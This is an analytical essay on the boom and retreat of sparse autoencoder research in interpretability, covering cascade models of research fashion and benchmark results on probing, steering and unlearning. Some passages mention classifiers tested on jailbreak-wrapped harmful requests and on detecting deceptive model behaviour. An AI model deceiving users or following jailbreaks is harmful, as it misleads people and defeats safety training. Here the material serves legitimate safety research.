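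The size of the effort also made the disappointment more informative. In an online exchange after the March announcement, Nanda said his team's test on harmful requests was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Others had also tried SAEs on practical tasks and failed, more flaws kept appearing, and the few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. Smith and colleagues argue that no single failure means much, because nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs best. If SAEs were a big step forward, though, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. This inference depends on how thoroughly people searched, since a lack of successes would have meant little if five people had looked for a few months.

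Finally, the researchers who reported the negative results had helped to create the boom. Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and, by Nanda's estimate, had used about 20 petabytes of storage to produce Gemma Scope. The team had a strong incentive to keep presenting the method as promising, but it published its negative results and speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested. Nanda says he wrote the post "slightly provocatively" to help researchers move on, and by July he thought that the field had corrected a fair bit. On this account, the field moved respectably fast for a science with no agreed way of measuring success, taking less than 18 months to go from Anthropic's first large study to a public reassessment by some of the method's best-known supporters.

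The weak point is that a large enough prize can justify almost any bet. A bet's value also depends on its odds, which the supporters of SAEs stated only loosely. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summarises Nanda's earlier view of mechanistic interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal". One in five and one in a thousand are both low chances, but they would justify very different numbers of researchers.

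Researchers can also manage a reasonable bet badly. In a talk published in December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled that in the first half of 2024 his team tried to improve some "pretty mediocre metrics" without knowing whether this helped. He did not think he had learned much in those months.

### The retreat went too far

Garriga-Alonso reports that people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should do something else. He thinks this is an overcorrection, though he has no success with SAEs to defend. They did not help his research at all, which was on small recurrent networks that he could analyse by hand. He also says he missed the peak of the hype in 2024 and so avoided the disappointment.

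He argues that researchers cannot fully understand how a language model thinks without finding the concepts it uses, which is the problem SAEs were meant to solve. He calls SAEs "humanity's best attempt to date" at finding them. If both claims are right, the fact that SAEs lose to linear probes is a poor reason to stop, because a probe only detects a concept that somebody has already chosen and does not discover which concepts the model uses. The sensible response to the flaws in SAEs is to make a better attempt at finding those concepts.

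He also thinks that SAEs already work fairly well. They account for only about 80% of the variation in activations, but a good portion of their latents make sense to a human reader, though many don't. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues treat the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE misses, as one more component of the model alongside the latents. A researcher can then check which components a particular behaviour depends on. The latents explain the behaviour well if the error hardly matters, and if it matters a lot, the researcher at least knows that the explanation is incomplete. An SAE with a mediocre average score can therefore still explain some behaviours well.

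Garriga-Alonso also gives little weight to the finding that SAEs score about as well on random networks as on trained ones. He thinks it mostly shows that automatic descriptions of latents are still poor, and he expects them to improve as language models get better at writing specific descriptions.

He has several ideas for better SAEs. A standard SAE processes each activation in isolation, although the language model has probably carried over concepts from earlier words. He suggests using the model's own attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, to help choose the latents. He would also try choosing them with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), and would keep adding latents while discarding those that do not help. More radically, concepts might be points lying between a set of extreme examples rather than directions. If so,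 SAEs could start working once they were redesigned around the right theory. Most of these ideas are speculative, but they support his claim that there is still a lot to try.

Marks thinks people drew the wrong lesson from Google DeepMind's experiment, which compared classifiers built from a few latents with ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. In his exchange with Nanda, he argued that even a perfect SAE, with no concept missing, might not have beaten the probes. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, an idea he considered plausible but never a central claim about SAEs. Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that he would have been content if SAEs had done nearly as well as the probes. He took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right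 concepts.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs more generally. They argue that SAEs underperform on tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, but do well where the aim is to discover concepts that nobody had specified. On this reading, the disappointing tests showed that SAEs were the wrong tool for finding known concepts, but did not test their use for discovery. Peng and colleagues accept that some readers may find the distinction too strong, and they do not rule out that SAEs will prove useful for known concepts too.

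Marks, by contrast, attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from cases in which researchers know what they are looking for but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For example, they might want to know whether a model tells users what it believes or what it thinks they believe. If both policies give the same answers on all the available examples, researchers cannot use labels on those examples to train a probe to distinguish them. An SAE might still help, because it learns its latents without labels and researchers can then inspect them.

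Potts thought the rush into SAEs was premature, but he is almost as critical of the way people left. He calls the change of attitude "shockingly abrupt" and suggests that it was irrational. He compares it to learning that jigsaws are useful for little besides cutting irregular curves and concluding that carpentry is useless.

He contrasts this with post-training, the work of refining a language model after its initial training. There too, some reports suggested that supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data, while others reported the opposite. Post-training researchers carried on without declaring a crisis. Potts also regrets that Google DeepMind's change of direction in December 2025 made many people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole. The team had given the goal of completely reverse-engineering large models about four years, when it might take 40 or even 400.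 He concedes that aiming for smaller, earlier successes makes more sense for researchers whose main concern is safety.

It is hard to know how long to be patient with a method. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that someone can always predict that SAEs will match probes in a year and be far ahead in two. He called this position unfalsifiable, though possibly true. His rule of thumb is that a method that will be useful in two years can probably do something useful now. He was more sympathetic to the argument that ambitious research is the best way to find practical tools, because SAEs came out of such research.

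### Where the views overlap and part

Nanda is hard to place in one camp. He defends the original bet, but he also told 80,000 Hours that the field was too focused on SAEs, even if its only goal had been to discover unknown concepts. He blames part of the enthusiasm on the subject, which he calls "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a problem that clever people find too fascinating to leave alone. Striking demonstrations made this worse, because most people saw the successes and missed the caveats. But he complains that readers often took his March post to mean that SAEs were terrible. He still considers them very good at suggesting hypotheses that researchers can test by other means.

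In the post, Smith and colleagues recommended a smaller retreat than some readers made. They wrote that future SAE work would be valuable if it focused on understanding and fixing the method's limitations and paid much less attention to small gains in sparsity and reconstruction.

Garriga-Alonso wants more work on SAEs, yet he explains the boom much as their critics do. He attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the number of excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. Potts thinks the influence of prominent researchers drove both the boom and the retreat. He says most negative evaluations of SAEs had little effect until influential insiders began to criticise the method, and then opinion turned quickly. If he is right, the field would have had less to abandon had it divided its effort among more methods.

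Even Hendrycks and Hiscott do not ask researchers to stop all work on mechanistic interpretability, so the dispute is mostly about how much effort SAEs deserved, and when. It turns on five questions:

1. Did researchers copy one another or judge for themselves? Potts and Hendrycks think deference to prominent people did much of the work. The defence of the boom as a reasonable bet is stronger if many researchers weighed the prospects separately.
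2. What did the tests against simpler methods find? Marks and Nanda disagree about what the same experiment measured, and Peng and colleagues think the results depend on the kind of task.
3. Could the decisive tests have come sooner? If a cheap comparison in early 2024 would have given the same answer, even a reasonable bet cost more than it had to.
4. What did the boom leave behind? Tools and findings that remain useful would count in its favour, even though SAEs fell short of the original hope.
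5. How many researchers should work on one method? People who agree that SAEs deserved a serious trial can still disagree about whether it needed so much of the field, and about what those researchers would otherwise have done.

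## Did researchers copy one another or judge for themselves?

If 50 researchers examine a method separately and all decide to work on it, their agreement is strong evidence that the method is promising. If only two examine it and the other 48 follow them, the agreement is little better as evidence than the judgement of the first two. From outside, the two cases look the same. Economists have studied this kind of following since the early 1990s and found that it can arise even among people who reason well and want only to be right.

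### How an informational cascade works

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who choose, one after another, between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, all the tips are equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 favour restaurant B. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes there. The second person can infer that tip. It cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up at A. Banerjee thinks that similar influences affect academics who choose a "hot" topic.

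An informational cascade is a run of choices in which each person sensibly ignores private evidence and copies those who chose earlier. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such runs end in a mistake. Their model also applies to researchers deciding in turn whether to adopt a new method that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each researcher has a private signal, such as a small experiment or a hunch, that is right 60% of the time. Each sees what earlier researchers chose but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

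The first researcher follows her signal. If the second researcher's signal agrees with her choice, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. When the method is in fact good, the first two decisions turn out like this:

| First signal | Second signal | Probability | Both adopt | Both reject | They split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 36% | 36% | – | – |
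| Favourable | Unfavourable | 24% | 12% | – | 12% |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 24% | – | 12% | 12% |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 16% | – | 16% | – |
| Total | | 100% | 48% | 28% | 24% |

If the first two researchers make different choices, those choices cancel out and the third decides as if she were first. If both adopt, the third adopts regardless of her own signal. Two adoptions happen 48% of the time when the method is good and 28% of the time when it is bad, so she puts the chance that it is good at 48/(48 + 28), or 63%. An unfavourable signal lowers this only to 53%, which still favours adopting. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from her choice, and everyone after her adopts as well.

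Two early rejections start a cascade in the same way. A split leads to another round with the same odds, so a good method ends in a cascade of rejection 28/(28 + 48) of the time, or about 37%. By symmetry, a bad method ends in a cascade of adoption equally often. Fewer than one group in 1,000 would still be undecided after ten people.

If 101 researchers instead revealed their signals and took a majority vote, the vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching other people's choices hardly helps. The group has enough evidence to decide much better, but nearly all of it stays private.

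A prominent first adopter can make things slightly worse. Suppose everyone knows that the first researcher's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's is right 60% of the time. If the second researcher's signal conflicts with the first's, he no longer tosses a coin, because the first signal is more reliable. Everyone copies the first researcher, so the group is wrong 39% of the time. Economists call such people fashion leaders. Copying a leader who is right 90% of the time would help the group, so the harm depends on how much more the leader knows. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect the adoption of a scientific theory to depend on the reputation of its early supporters, since few people can examine the evidence for every major theory themselves.

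Cascades are also fragile, and a single credible result can reverse one. However long a cascade lasts, confidence stays at 63%, because nobody after the second researcher adds any information. If a public test that is right 75% of the time comes out against the method, confidence falls to 36%. Even a researcher with a favourable signal then reaches only 46%, so everyone who chooses after the test rejects the method. An unfavourable test only as reliable as one private signal would lower confidence to 53%, and the next researcher's choice would again depend on their own signal. The reversal can also be a mistake, since there is still a 36% chance that the method is good after the stronger test.

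Real people sometimes behave this way. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment in which finance professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

### Other reasons for making the same choice

Researchers can converge on a method without a cascade. They may all have seen the same evidence, or they may expect a popular topic to help their careers. New tools may have made the method cheap to use, or a mentor may have assigned it. Each cause should leave somewhat different traces:

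| Cause | How the concentration grows | What happens after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Informational cascade | Newcomers follow earlier choices, even against their own evidence | One credible public result can turn nearly everyone |
| Shared evidence | Separate groups adopt the method soon after the same finding | People leave as results accumulate, whoever reports them |
| Career reward | It is strongest among people who need papers or approval | Private doubters stay until employers and reviewers lose interest |
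| Falling costs | Numbers rise after each release of tools | Many people keep using the method, because the tools still work |
| Mentors' choices | Topics cluster by mentor | Scholars change topic when their mentors do |

Cascades and career rewards can both lead researchers to imitate others, but the researchers' beliefs differ. Someone in a cascade thinks the popular method is the better choice. Banerjee contrasts this with a model by Scharfstein and Stein, in which people imitate others because they are rewarded for convincing somebody else that they are right. A researcher with that incentive might write a paper about SAEs even while thinking they were hopeless.

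The causes also differ in how long they can sustain conformity. When people benefit from doing what others do, or suffer for being different, conformity becomes more robust as more people join. A cascade is the only cause for which this isn't true. If researchers suddenly abandon an approach after modest evidence against it, that therefore somewhat favours a cascade, although scholars whose mentors change their minds could leave just as suddenly.

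### From separate discoveries to a common choice

Shared evidence best explains why the earliest adopters took up sparse autoencoders. In December 2022, Conjecture's researchers said that Anthropic's recent results on superposition had led them to look for a way to separate overlapping features. They had talked to a couple of other researchers already working on the same problem. None of them had thought it obvious that a simple autoencoder would recover the true features, and Conjecture's team was slightly surprised when it did.

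Anthropic's researchers reached SAEs partly by elimination, and the reasons they gave were about how the methods work, with no appeal to popularity. Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without superposition, but gave up because the neurons remained polysemantic. They also tried several established dictionary-learning algorithms. They preferred the SAE because it could handle billions of activations, and because they worried that stronger algorithms might recover features that the language model itself could not access.

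Bricken and colleagues describe the work outside Anthropic as independent investigations of SAEs, prompted by the same paper on superposition. But the groups were in contact. Conjecture's team thanked Trenton Bricken for comments on its report, and he replicated its toy experiment at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they were building on Conjecture's work, and Lee Sharkey was an author of both studies. Cunningham was at MATS, so mentorship played a part even at this stage. All this is probably best counted as two lines of work that knew about each other. Each produced its own experiments, so their agreement is more informative than two choices in a cascade, but two lines of work are far fewer than the dozens of separate judgements that the later crowd might seem to represent.

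The causes of the growth in 2024 are harder to separate. Falling costs came too late to explain the first wave of newcomers, but they probably explain part of the second and may help explain why researchers kept publishing SAE studies in 2026, well after the retreat began. Career rewards probably mattered to scholars who needed a paper quickly. But reviewers at ICLR scored SAE submissions no higher than other interpretability work, and a crowded topic makes it harder to be original. Senior researchers at the big companies, who had less need of a quick paper, also chose SAEs.

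Mentorship fits the evidence better. SAEs were much more common in the MATS work on Rigg's list than in the other interpretability submissions. Cascades can also produce local differences like this. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of tonsillectomy, which doctors performed on millions of children without support from controlled studies. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others triple it, and differences in medical opinion were the only explanation anyone could find. Similarly, Potts's group at Stanford could read the same SAE papers as everyone else, yet it kept working on causal methods. However, the group also had expertise and a method of its own to develop, so its choice does not show that people elsewhere were copying.

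The cascade model assumes that people see one another's choices but not their reasons, and this assumption is where it fits SAE research least well. SAE researchers published experiments, code and thousands of latents that anyone could inspect. In a version of the model where everyone can also see the evidence behind earlier choices, the group eventually settles on the better option.

A cascade could still develop if researchers shared their successes more readily than their failures. Kantamneni and colleagues found surprisingly few published reports of SAEs failing to help when they wrote their comparison with linear probes. Some relevant evidence also attracted little notice. In the online discussion where Marks and Nanda debated the March announcement, another researcher recalled that a very simple method had worked well for both steering and classification in experiments at MATS in 2023.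 The method subtracts the average activation for one class of examples from the average for another. The results appeared only as a figure in a paper on representation engineering, and the researcher now thought they should have received more attention. The experiments did not include SAEs, which Cunningham was just starting to work on in the same programme.

### Whose criticism counted

Potts thinks criticism of SAEs had little influence until insiders joined in. His own group had stated its verdict against SAEs in the title of *AxBench*, which came out in January 2025, two months before Google DeepMind's announcement. On his account, researchers responded to who was making the criticism as much as to the evidence.

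Two months is a short time in which to abandon a research programme, though, and the insiders had paid attention to the outsiders. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results would not have justified a change of direction without parallel work, including AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study, and a study of unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge). Kantamneni and colleagues worked under Nanda's supervision, so they were not really outsiders. The AxBench team belonged to a rival tradition and was not promoting an SAE method of its own. Its criticism may therefore have spread in two steps, first to a few insiders and then through them to people who had paid it little attention.

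Readers can reasonably give insiders' criticism more weight. Suppose a rival group would publish a negative result 80% of the time if SAEs were poor and 40% of the time if they were good. The method's supporters are more reluctant and would publish one 50% and 10% of the time, respectively. A reader who started at 50% would then believe SAEs were poor with 67% probability after a negative result from the rivals, and 83% after one from the supporters. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an admission against one's own interest is persuasive. The insiders had also spent longer trying to make SAEs work.

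This reasoning does not justify ignoring rivals altogether, since their result still raises the reader's estimate from 50% to 67%. Other researchers could also check AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen did so in 2026, they brought SAEs close to the performance of LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model with relatively little compute, by using supervision to select and label the latents. Anyone who suspected in early 2025 that SAEs could do better than the benchmark showed therefore had a point, and may have been judging the evidence instead of deferring to Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

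A forum comment from early 2025 comes closest to the reasoning in the cascade model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), as the paper was first titled, had found that SAEs score about as well on random networks as on trained ones. People were comparing this finding to a famous study that used a dead salmon to cast doubt on brain-scan research. The commenter expected the bad news to be overblown, writing that SAEs made up half of mechanistic interpretability and that it seemed unlikely that "so many talented people went astray".

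The strength of this argument depends on whether those people judged for themselves. In the example with 60% signals, a majority of 101 independent researchers is right 98% of the time, but a cascade is right only 63% of the time, however many people join it. The commenter was a self-described outsider who wanted to know what to believe, so the comment is only weak evidence of how researchers chose their topics.

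The replies discussed the evidence rather than appealing to the popularity of SAEs, though they may have been too generous to SAEs. One researcher pointed out that Anthropic had already trained an SAE on a network with random weights in 2023. Many of the latents responded to a single token, and Anthropic's team could make little sense of the others. Single-token latents are the easiest kind for a language model to describe, so they can score well even when the network has learned nothing. The same researcher had found a latent in a trained model that tracked a token's position in the text, and did not expect to find one like it in a random network.

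Several critics of SAEs had also hoped for a different result. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but they published their negative results. People in a pure cascade don't act on their own evidence, but a researcher who follows others into a subject then runs experiments and gathers more evidence. Many people may therefore have chosen SAEs because a mentor or a famous laboratory had, and then judged the method for themselves.

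Researchers' varied reactions to the March announcement support this. Marks came to think many people had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. He thought those people had good reason to change their minds substantially. He had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way to cluster activations, so the news mattered less to him. Nanda said members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. Another researcher in the discussion had already moved mostly to other work after some early experiments.

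The wider retreat was still suspiciously fast, because Smith and colleagues had warned that no single negative result justified a large change of mind. But according to Potts, Anthropic also seemed to leave SAEs behind in March 2025, in favour of related methods such as transcoders, which use sparse latents to imitate what one component of a model computes. Researchers who saw two leading teams change course in the same month might have followed them without reading their reasons, or might have concluded that there were now better things to work on.

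### What evidence would decide it

Papers and forum posts record what people chose and how they explained it afterwards, but seldom what they believed before learning what others had chosen. A researcher who found Anthropic's latents convincing could have written the same project proposal as one who simply trusted Anthropic. Without data on how individuals made their choices, nobody can say how much of the boom was copying.

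Ideally, one could rerun 2024 several times and see whether SAEs won each time. Experimenters have done something similar with music by letting people download songs in several separate online markets, where each person could see what earlier visitors to the same market had chosen. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that the popularity rankings in different markets had very little correlation. Separate research communities should usually settle on the same method if they are mostly responding to shared evidence, but the winning method should vary if they are in cascades.

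Dated records about individuals would be the best practical substitute. MATS applications could show which topics people preferred before they had a mentor, and comparing applicants a mentor narrowly accepted with those the mentor narrowly rejected would help isolate the mentor's influence. Project records could show whether newcomers switched to Gemma 2 models once free SAEs for them were available, as we would expect if cost was decisive. Private forecasts from the time would be especially useful. People who worked on SAEs despite doubting them were probably responding to career rewards or to their mentors, while those who were confident in SAEs despite their own poor results would look more like members of a cascade.

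Programmes could collect such forecasts in future by asking scholars to write down their views before they hear from senior researchers. Similarly, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones.

An experiment could test whether researchers give insiders too much weight. Researchers would read the same negative result about a method, attributed at random to a leading laboratory that had promoted the method, a leading laboratory with no stake in it, or a little-known university group with no stake. They would then say how much the result changed their plans. If prestige matters most, the two laboratories should be about equally persuasive, and both should be more persuasive than the university group. If researchers are responding to an admission against interest, the laboratory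 that had promoted the method should persuade them most.

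## What the tests against simpler methods found

An SAE can lose to a simpler method for different reasons. Sparse dictionaries may be unsuited to the task, so even a perfect one would lose. The particular dictionary may be poor or its latents badly labelled, in which case a better version could win. Or the score may not measure what researchers care about, in which case winning or losing means little. From late 2024, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods at detecting properties of text, steering models and removing knowledge. Others compared trained SAEs with partly random ones to see whether their usual scores differed.

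### Detecting harmful requests

Before Google DeepMind's announcement of March 2025, Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To make this harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts meant to get round a model's safety training, for example by setting up a role-play. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The training set had 4,046 examples. A shifted test set had another 3,850, with requests from other collections, jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen, and new ways of making alarming requests harmless.

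The team included the shifted set because a classifier can do well on familiar data for the wrong reason. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team expected SAEs to help because a classifier that relies on a few understandable latents should be less likely to learn such accidental patterns than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation.

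They scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Linear probes scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted set. Classifiers with a single latent could not fit the training data. Those with about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

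The SAEs may have done worse than the linear probes because the team had trained them on ordinary text, which didn't include the model's own side of a conversation. So the team trained new SAEs on chats and gave the existing ones extra training on chats. The two approaches helped about equally. The extra training closed about half the gap to the probes, and in some cases the best single latent came close to matching them.

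In another experiment, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUROC by less than 0.003 on familiar data, but on the shifted set it lowered it by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so the restriction to a few latents cannot explain the drop. The reconstructions had lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts, so a researcher who checked only familiar data would not have noticed.

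Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the failure and suspect that several of them apply:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a blurred form.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- Accidental patterns may have latents just as clean as those for the real signal, so a classifier with few latents has no reason to prefer the real signal.

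Better training could fix blurred or missing latents, but it would not help if harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts. Researchers could delete latents that respond to accidental patterns. The team had in effect already done this by using SAEs to clean the data, which also helped the linear probes.

The result is strong evidence about this task and these SAEs, but it could not have shown SAEs to be better, because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. To give SAEs a chance to outperform ordinary probes, researchers had to find conditions in which those probes struggle.

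### Probing with scarce or flawed data

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half the labels at random. For eight tasks they also changed the test examples, for instance by translating them.

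Their main comparison simulates a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. The practitioner tries five ordinary methods, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and records its score on the test set. The practitioner then adds SAE probes to the options and chooses again. If SAEs are useful, the test score should rise, but it can also fall. Suppose the ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both sets, while the SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation set by luck and 0.88 on the test set. The practitioner switches to the SAE probe, and the test score falls by 0.02.

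With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. When data were scarce or unbalanced, it selected SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average did not improve. Validation data are misleading when labels are wrong or the test examples differ in kind from the training examples, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe there. The SAE probe did not meaningfully improve on the linear probe when labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test examples differed.

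One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", shows how this can happen. It detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the examples into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent represented some English words rather than the concept its description suggested. Removing latents that looked irrelevant to the task helped a little on some datasets, but far too little to make up for the drop.

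This study also explained why researchers at Anthropic had reported, in October 2024, a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. Their classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the SAE probes could now draw on the whole prompt, while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. Once ordinary probes could learn which tokens to use, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline. Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole prompt, but it took the highest value of each number in the activation, which works poorly because a single number seldom has a meaning of its own.

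The study covers enough tasks to support a general conclusion about known concepts. Someone with labelled examples and a good set of ordinary probes should not expect an SAE to improve results on average. SAEs won on some datasets, but validation scores did not reliably identify which ones. Kantamneni and colleagues call their work a single data point and not a wholesale critique of SAEs. Other studies had similar results, including one by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

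### Steering

*AxBench* tested whether a method could make a model bring a given concept into its answers. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly matched it, which should have favoured SAEs. The methods that learn from labels received 144 examples per concept, all written by language models. The steered model then answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

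score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the others scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½), or 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. An answer about bridges that doesn't address the question therefore scores zero, as does a perfect answer to the question that never mentions a bridge.

The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. These are the average scores for the most relevant methods:

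| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
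| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

SAEs steered badly, but still better than linear probes, which were among the best methods for detection. Evidently, a direction that is good for detecting a concept is not always good for producing it. The results were also a setback for steering in general, because most other methods that add a direction to the activations were far behind prompting too. The exception was ReFT-r1, a new method introduced in the same paper as the benchmark, but it still fell well short of prompting on the larger model.

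The SAEs scored poorly on detection mostly because of their labels. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a suitable latent, but Neuronpedia's descriptions pointed to a different one. However, a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, scoring 0.914. Choosing latents from labelled examples also didn't improve steering, where the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. *AxBench* attributes part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

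Jørgensen and Hansen followed up this point in their partial rebuttal of May 2026. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent in a Gemma Scope SAE, they measured how well its activity in a post predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They then used AxBench's scoring to test whether each latent steered the model towards its tag. On several forums, the average score was about the same as the LoRA score in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

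The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the forum tags than on AxBench's concepts, probably because the tags were simpler, so LoRA might have done better on them too. The selection of the best pairs matters even more. AxBench tested whether an SAE could steer towards a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's rebuttal started with an SAE and 
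looked for concepts it could steer towards. That result is little help to somebody who wants a model to discuss a particular subject, even if the SAE works well for 50 others.

Still, the rebuttal shows that poor labels had lowered SAEs' scores. When the researchers tested 100 random latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions, they got scores much like AxBench's, so differences in procedure probably explain little of the improvement. Simpler concepts cannot explain all of it either, because they should have helped both methods, yet the new labels mostly closed the gap between SAEs and prompting on the score for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe SAE steering as "controlled" damage to the model and do not recommend it for products. They see its main value in checking whether a latent's label is accurate.

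In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each one's interpretability score with its steering score. The two scores had a Kendall coefficient of 0.298. This coefficient is roughly the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs and disappeared in the least sparse.

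Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's predictions for the next token. This improved steering scores by 53% on average over the best existing selection rule. Among the latents they chose, interpretability no longer predicted how well a latent steered. A researcher who picks latents because their descriptions are clear may therefore pass over the most effective ones. But the improvement is only relative to other ways of using SAEs. If AxBench's SAE score of 0.165 rose by 53%, it would be about 0.25, roughly level with the score for the difference between average activations and far below LoRA's.

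*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, November 2026) reported a more favourable result for SAEs. Morise tried to make models ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. The method combined many latents into one steering direction, chosen to make the pattern of active latents resemble the pattern on examples of that type. On Gemma 2 9B, steering beat a plain instruction for five of the seven question types. The largest difference was for questions about the scope of a claim, where steering succeeded 92.5% of the time and the instruction 25.5%.

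This is an exception to the rule that prompting wins, but a limited one. An instruction that fails three times out of four may be a poor instruction. For each type of question, Morise also reported the best score from dozens of steering settings, whereas a fixed prompt has no strength to adjust. The only other steering method in the comparison also used SAEs, so the experiment does not show whether a direction computed from the same examples without an SAE would have worked equally well.

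### Removing knowledge

The earliest of these tests had a more mixed result than its reputation suggests. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models. From 1,273 multiple-choice questions, they kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four answers, to exclude lucky guesses. This left 172 questions for one model.

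They looked for latents that were often active on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents became active, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number, because setting it to zero left the model's knowledge intact. They tested one latent, which responded to text about evolution and natural selection, on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent at zero, the model still chose the right answer with more than 99% probability. It switched to a wrong answer only when the value approached −20, nearly twice as far from zero as the latent's highest natural value on the biology texts, which was about 11.

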